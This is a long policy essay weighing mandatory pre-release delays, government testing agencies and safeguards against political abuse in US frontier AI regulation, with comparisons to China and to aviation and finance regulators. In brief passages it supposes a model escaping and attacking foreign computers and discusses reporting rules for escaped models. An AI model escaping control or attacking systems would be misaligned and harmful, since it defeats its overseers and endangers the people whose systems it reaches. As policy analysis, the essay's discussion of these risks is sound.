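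At the other extreme, if the catastrophe is human extinction, almost any rule would look worthwhile. At $1 million per life for eight billion people, the delay would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 39,000. People should be wary of this calculation, because nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and the same reasoning could justify one delay after another.

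The result depends most on how far the rule would reduce the risk, which is also the hardest input to estimate. Someone who sees a 5% chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe from the next generation should accept the delay if it removes about a fifth of the risk, while someone who sees a 0.5% chance should reject it even if it removes all of the risk. They could still agree on audits that cause no delay, since even a tiny reduction in risk would justify the cost.

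### What the sum leaves out

Safety research done during the delay would also protect people from later models. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones they had. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. A single 75-day delay is between a tenth and a fifth of that time, and it would help only if developers used it for safety work.

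Oversight could also prevent accidents that provoke much harsher rules. Aviation authorities grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and American airlines could not fly it for 20 months, about eight times as long as the delay in the example. An accident can hurt careful companies too. Germany sped up the closure of its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost roughly €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution.

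The effect on public trust is harder to estimate. Parekh notes that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in several states in November 2026, including Texas and Ohio. Voters dislike data centres for many reasons besides catastrophic risk, so a safety law might not change their minds. But if it made people more willing to accept AI, faster building and adoption would make up some of the lost time.

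Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built or maliciously used AI, and oversight that delays AI would also delay those defences. If a rule binds only American companies, China can use the delay to catch up.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead range from almost nothing to more than a year. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Chinese state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October.

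Measured in time, the gap looks much larger. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April, CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested at that point. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

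The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. When both models can answer nearly every question, even a large difference in ability shows up as a few percentage points. Developers can also tune their models to published tests, deliberately or not. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

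In June a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, appeared to narrow the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one released four months earlier. The following month, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a model from the Beijing company Moonshot had nearly erased America's lead, partly because it beat the best American models in a test of web page and app design.

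In one hacking test, however, Kimi K3 trailed the best American models. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AISI asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 did complete AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, a simulation no model had completed before April.

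### What a delay would do to the lead

Epoch AI puts the average US lead over China at seven months. A 14-day wait uses up about 7% of that lead, Anthropic's six-week delay about 20%, and a 75-day wait about 35%. If the lead were four months, the low end of Epoch AI's range, a 75-day wait would use up 61% of it. Three 75-day waits, one before each of three training runs, would use up the whole seven-month lead.

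A month of lead is also worth more as progress speeds up. If both countries were on the trend METR measured, a seven-month lead would let American models complete tasks nearly four times as long as Chinese models could. If the American models were delayed by 75 days, they could still complete tasks more than twice as long.

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", but he suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months, a quarter of its lead, making its AI safe. A quarter of a seven-month lead is about 53 days, which is longer than Anthropic's six-week delay but shorter than a 75-day wait. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that by September 2026 his limit for time spent on safety was the whole lead, and quotes his warning that China could use AI-driven drones to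 dominate democracies.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei never explains how a slightly better model becomes military power. An army also needs factories, energy, minerals and trained engineers, and China may lead in some of these whichever country has the best model. He adds that a large American lead could be dangerous, because Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or American AI projects before the lead became permanent. His criticism makes a short delay look less risky, but one side could still gain a lead in cyberattacks that the other couldn't defend against.

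Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the American industry has used the rivalry with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. This is a reason to check the size of the lead instead of taking the companies' word for it.

Export controls could win back more time than a short review would take. In a policy paper described by The Decoder, Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic profits if its Chinese competitors are short of chips, but Brookings also reports that a lack of computing power holds Chinese developers back. Mowshowitz lists three export-control bills that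 Amodei supports, including the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling.

Chinese companies can also close the gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities. Distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is strong in some areas and weak at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricted chips and cracked down on distillation.

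If Chinese models depend heavily on copying American ones, holding back an American release would also hold back the Chinese model that copies it. *America First*, an essay that calls its own argument speculation, suggests that American developers could then slow down together without losing their lead. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models, and a company that had stolen a model's weights would not need to wait for its release.

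Theft could reduce the lead over China by more than any of the proposed waits would. If a Chinese company had a one-in-five chance of stealing a model it would otherwise need seven months to match, the expected loss would be about 43 days of lead. A security rule that halved that chance would save about 21 days, more than a 14-day wait would lose.

### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese developers already face a form of oversight that American ones do not. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first group of these risks concerns content that violates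 "core socialist values".

China's AI rules mainly aim to control what the public reads. The 2023 rules exempt research and services not offered to the public in China, so they do not cover dangerous tests inside a laboratory. A government-backed framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is not binding.

Political screening does not seem to have made the models much safer in other ways. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the test. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Better safeguards would offer only limited protection because both models are open-weight.

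China could still tighten its rules quickly, since it already has a registration system and the power to keep a service off the market. It is unclear whether China wants to do so for safety reasons, but American diplomats now have a formal way to ask the Chinese government.

### The agreement on incidents

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from each side. Officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

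Neither announcement commits either country to limit its developers. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs and contrasts Trump's dismissal of the dangers with Xi's remark that AI must develop under human control. But if an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might assume that the Pentagon had ordered the attack, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation.

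The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a nuclear hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. Each country could detect the banned explosions from a distance, so it did not need the other's permission to check. A training run is much harder to detect from abroad, so an agreement to slow AI down would probably need inspectors in data centres or a reliable way to track chips.

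The channel also depends on each government finding out about incidents in its own country. California requires developers to report an escaped model only in limited circumstances, and no federal law requires it. The United States might therefore be unable to keep a promise to warn China about an escaped model, because the developer may not have reported the escape.

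## Whether a democratic government can do the job without abusing it

The officials who apply a safety law might be unable to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. They might also use the law to punish a company the president dislikes. Making an agency more competent means giving it more staff, access and power, which would also let it do more harm if officials abused it.

### What government testers have to work with

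CAISI, the federal testing centre, has about $15 million to spend in 2026, a third of it from a loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its British counterpart, AISI, reports funding of £66 million (about $88 million) a year. The British government promised AISI another £120 million in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three.

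| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140, over 40 of them in AI safety |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Compulsory since August 2026 |
| Power over a dangerous model | None | None | Can order changes or withdrawal, and fine the provider |

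CAISI's lack of independence may be a bigger problem than its budget. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some think the arrangement could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings.

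Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The centre later published its findings on the Chinese model Kimi K3, so the restriction seems to apply mainly to American models.

AISI shows what a better-funded body can do. In April, it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published results six days after Anthropic announced the model (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The New York Times, 2026). It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The developers' documents for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

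But AISI depends on the companies' cooperation and doesn't learn how they train their models. Its best-paid staff below senior leadership earn £145,000 (about $195,000), roughly half of what Karpf says Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs. Many of them gave up much higher pay to work there, so a government can recruit good people without matching the industry's salaries, though it's less certain that it could recruit several hundred.

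The European AI Office has the opposite problem. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can demand a model's source code, but he considers it badly under-resourced. He cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that its whole AI safety unit has just over 40 staff.

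The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with companies as the office's "first tool of choice". The office can learn a lot from these talks, but a company that expects it to avoid confrontation can use them to stall.

The American government has more expertise outside CAISI. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the National Security Agency (NSA) the only federal agency able to test the best models properly. Even if that is right, the NSA's expertise is in hacking, breaking foreign codes and protecting American ones, and that expertise would be of little use in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The agency also does most of its work in secret.

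Congress could afford to build up CAISI. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million for it, about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualised revenue as of August. But the White House could still dismiss CAISI's director, even if the centre had more money.

### Three precedents for relying on the industry

Even a well-funded agency would need help from people who know the models well, many of whom work for the developers. Regulators of aircraft, stockbrokers and banks have all had to decide how far to rely on the companies they oversee.

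The FAA, which certifies aircraft, lets some manufacturers' engineers approve parts of a new design on its behalf. The FAA appointed these engineers at Boeing until 2009, when it began letting Boeing choose and manage them. During the development of the 737 MAX, the number of certification plans delegated to Boeing rose from 28 of 87 to 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of the Boeing engineers who replied said they perceived undue pressure in this work.

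Late in development, Boeing expanded the role of a flight-control system called MCAS, which later pushed down the noses of two planes that crashed. The company admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Flying reached its safest level while the FAA was delegating much of its work to manufacturers, so relying on them doesn't always end in disaster. But the FAA had given up too much control over who did the checking at Boeing. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each engineer who did this checking and made it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with them.

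The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would work for an outside organisation, which should protect them from the pressure Boeing's engineers felt. That protection would be weak if the developer could choose the organisation and replace it after a critical report. MCAS also shows why evaluators need to follow a model through development. If a developer changes a model after testing, the evaluators have to know and be able to test it again.

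FINRA, the stockbrokers' industry body that Hassabis took as his model, shows that an industry can pay for a large regulator. Its member firms paid $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024, according to Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*. That is more than 60 times CAISI's budget.

FINRA's record with powerful firms is less encouraging. In "The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers" (2014), the law professor Andrew Tuch examined FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. According to Tech Trenches, he found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered securities offering. Tuch called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure.

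A low number of sanctions could mean that few bankers broke the rules. FINRA also disciplines hundreds of ordinary brokers in a typical year, so it does enforce its rules. It may be easier to catch a broker who cheats a client than to judge a bank's advice on a complicated merger, and judging whether a frontier model is safe is more like judging the merger advice.

FINRA's example therefore supports making developers pay for oversight, but not letting them control it. Hassabis's proposed body would at first consult developers when designing its tests, and only later build secret tests of its own. Tech Trenches proposes independent tests from the start, public funding, and conflict-of-interest rules set by law. A compulsory fee on developers could replace the public funding if they had no say in how the agency spent it.

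**Bank examiners.** Government examiners have worked inside large American banks for decades. By early 2010, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency knew of 700 complaints from Wells Fargo employees about abuses linked to sales targets. The agency did not penalise the bank until 2016, by which time staff had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. A 2009 review by finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its bank supervisors were too deferential to the banks and afraid to speak up.

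"The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance" (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, is more encouraging. They compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors because of how they ranked by size in their Federal Reserve district. The banks that received more attention made safer loans, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. The economists worked for the New York Fed, which supervises banks, so they had a stake in the findings.

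Wells Fargo's examiners had the access that Amodei wants for evaluators, but their agency failed to act on what they learned. An AI law could require the AI regulator to answer a serious warning from an embedded evaluator within, say, two weeks. It could also require the regulator to move evaluators between companies every few years, and ban evaluators from joining a company they had recently examined. American law already imposes a one-year wait on some senior bank examiners.

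Private auditors can also do honest work if the client doesn't control their pay. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particle pollution, but the true figure was 59%. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

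Licensed AI auditors could work the same way, but their findings would be harder to recheck than a chimney measurement, because two experts can run the same test on a model and disagree about how dangerous the result is. The agency would need enough experts of its own to settle such disagreements.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute provides the clearest evidence that an American government might abuse power over AI developers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger military systems.

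The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. According to Hickey (2026) in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, one designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed its challenge to that designation on 9 March.

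| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's ban on Claude for now | 8 April: leaves the designation in force for now |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation was unlawful retaliation | 25 September: upholds the designation, 2–1 |

After the first rulings, Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon but could work for other agencies, according to MeriTalk. Defence contractors could use Claude, though not for their Pentagon work.

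In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) recorded that the Pentagon still classified the company as a risk after her ruling.

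The judges in Washington were more deferential. At the hearing in May, two of the three questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority later accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

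The Pentagon had a legitimate concern. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports its argument that Anthropic might cut off the military at any time because of the company's "ideological" views. An army can't rely on software that the supplier might disable during a war. But the Pentagon could have bought a different model. Restricting what other contractors could use put pressure on Anthropic beyond the loss of the Pentagon's own business.

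The courts were also slow. The appeals court accepted in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It agreed to speed up the case but still took more than five months to reach its main ruling. If an agency blocked a new model for that long, the model might be out of date before its developer won in court.

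### How officials held back models in the summer of 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, because American law can treat showing them sensitive technology as an export. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

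According to Anthropic, officials were worried that users could bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with hacking. The company considered the weakness narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence. White House officials, cabinet secretaries and business leaders fought over the decision. By the end of June the Commerce Department had allowed a limited return of Mythos, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "significant progress" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

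Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, two weeks after news of the request broke.

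The legal basis was much weaker in OpenAI's case. The Commerce Department had used a law against Anthropic, though one about exports. The White House only made a request of OpenAI, and an official later denied having given the company clearance, because no permission was necessary (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to agree.

The delay may have made GPT-5.6 safer. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Outsiders can't judge whether the changes justified the wait, because neither side has published the evidence.

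Trump had also signed an executive order in June that set up a more regular process for testing models' hacking ability. It asks developers to give the government access to any model above a classified threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The NSA's director helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch the agency's mistakes. On 3 August the White House finished the voluntary framework that ARI's coalition later asked Trump to publish. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose even the framework's start date.

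### The request to pause cryptography research

The government also tried to slow research that had not yet led to a product. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that protects encrypted data. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause the work, partly because China might steal it. He adds that it is unclear whether all of them did.

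On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for disclosing such findings carefully but not for slowing the research, because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies.

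This is the easiest of the government's interventions to defend, because publishing a working attack on encryption could expose banks and hospitals before they had time to replace their software. The request also helped the public by leading the NSA to issue a warning and guidance on moving to stronger encryption.

VandeHei approves of how officials handled it, but he reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Voters can't tell whether these decisions prevented a disaster, helped one company against another, or did neither.

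### Should this government get more power, or a law to limit it?

Someone could conclude from these events that a government willing to punish a developer should not gain the legal power to block models. A company that releases a new model every few months would constantly need the agency's goodwill. Officials could then influence the company without blocking a model, because the company would avoid criticising a president who might hold up its next release.

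American presidents have tried to use licensing against their critics before. In September 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Richard Nixon said in a recorded conversation that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon filed for the licences of its Florida stations. The paper kept the licences after an expensive fight.

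The same events could also support passing a law. Officials held back Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without one, so refusing to pass one would not keep them from blocking models. Axios called these decisions "improvised regulation" and reported that officials privately admitted a total hands-off approach was untenable. A statute could at least require officials to give reasons and let the companies appeal. Export control law exempts most decisions from the usual rules that let companies challenge federal agencies in court, so a developer could easily have stronger rights under an AI statute than Anthropic had in June.

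A statute would limit the government's power only if it replaced the improvised methods instead of adding to them. If officials could still use export controls whenever the new law was inconvenient, they would just have one more way to pressure a company. Congress could make the new procedure the only legal way to keep a model from American customers on safety grounds.

Congress tried something similar with surveillance in 1978, when it set out the only legal means of wiretapping Americans in foreign intelligence cases and created a special court to approve the wiretaps. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass that court, and the public did not find out until 2005. The law did not prevent the abuse, but it gave critics a clear rule to cite, and the administration put the surveillance under the court's supervision in 2007.

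The argument for a statute is stronger, provided that Congress closes the other routes. If it does not, people who distrust the current administration have good reason to oppose a power to block products. They have much less reason to oppose compulsory audits and incident reports. Officials could misuse these, for example by auditing a critic more often than its competitors, but they could not use them to stop a product.

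### Safeguards against misuse

Congress could limit the agency to named risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This would bar it from blocking a model on the grounds that the developer refused to help with surveillance. But the limit would not have prevented the order against Fable 5, since any list of named risks would include hacking. It would also not affect the Pentagon's designations, which rested on procurement law, so Congress would have to amend that law as well.

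Requiring officials to give written reasons would have helped Anthropic in June. The requirement would have to cover requests as well as orders, because officials could otherwise avoid it by asking a company to delay a model voluntarily, as they did with OpenAI. The reasons could stay secret where publishing them would help attackers, as long as the developer, a court and the relevant congressional committees could read them.

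Deadlines matter because a long delay can do as much damage as a refusal. The law might let the agency hold a release for 14 days in an emergency. The developer could then release the model unless a judge extended the hold. Such a hold would have covered the two weeks between the news of the White House's request and the general release of GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's case, the government would have had to go to court in late June.

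The Supreme Court imposed similar rules on film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case, instead of leaving the distributor to sue. The Court based these rules on freedom of speech, which may not protect an AI model in the same way, but Congress could still write them into a statute.

**Court review** is weaker than it sounds when officials invoke national security, as the appeals court's deference to Hegseth suggests. A statute could require judges to examine the technical evidence themselves, with help from experts who have security clearances. Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's draft bill applies here too, because some dangers require action before a judge can rule. Letting the agency act first and defend its decision in court within days would address much of his concern.

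Independent appointment might have protected Collin Burns's job at CAISI. Congress could give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct. But since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly narrowed Congress's power to protect agency heads from the president, so this safeguard might not survive a legal challenge.

Dividing the work among several bodies would be safer. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that non-profit research centres with long-term government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's standards. These centres don't depend on developers for money. An official who wanted to block a model for political reasons would then have to contradict outside experts in writing.

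With a **sunset clause**, the power would expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. Congress can only use this well if it knows what the agency has been doing. After 2001, Congress repeatedly renewed the surveillance provision that the NSA used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. It ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the provision was due to expire, but only after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had revealed the programme.

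**Whistleblower protection** should cover government staff and evaluators as well as developers' employees, whom California's law already protects. The two former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISI's new reporting arrangements asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. A law could let government staff and evaluators take even classified evidence to an inspector general or to Congress without losing their jobs. They could then report an agency that approved a dangerous model to please the president or blocked a safe one.
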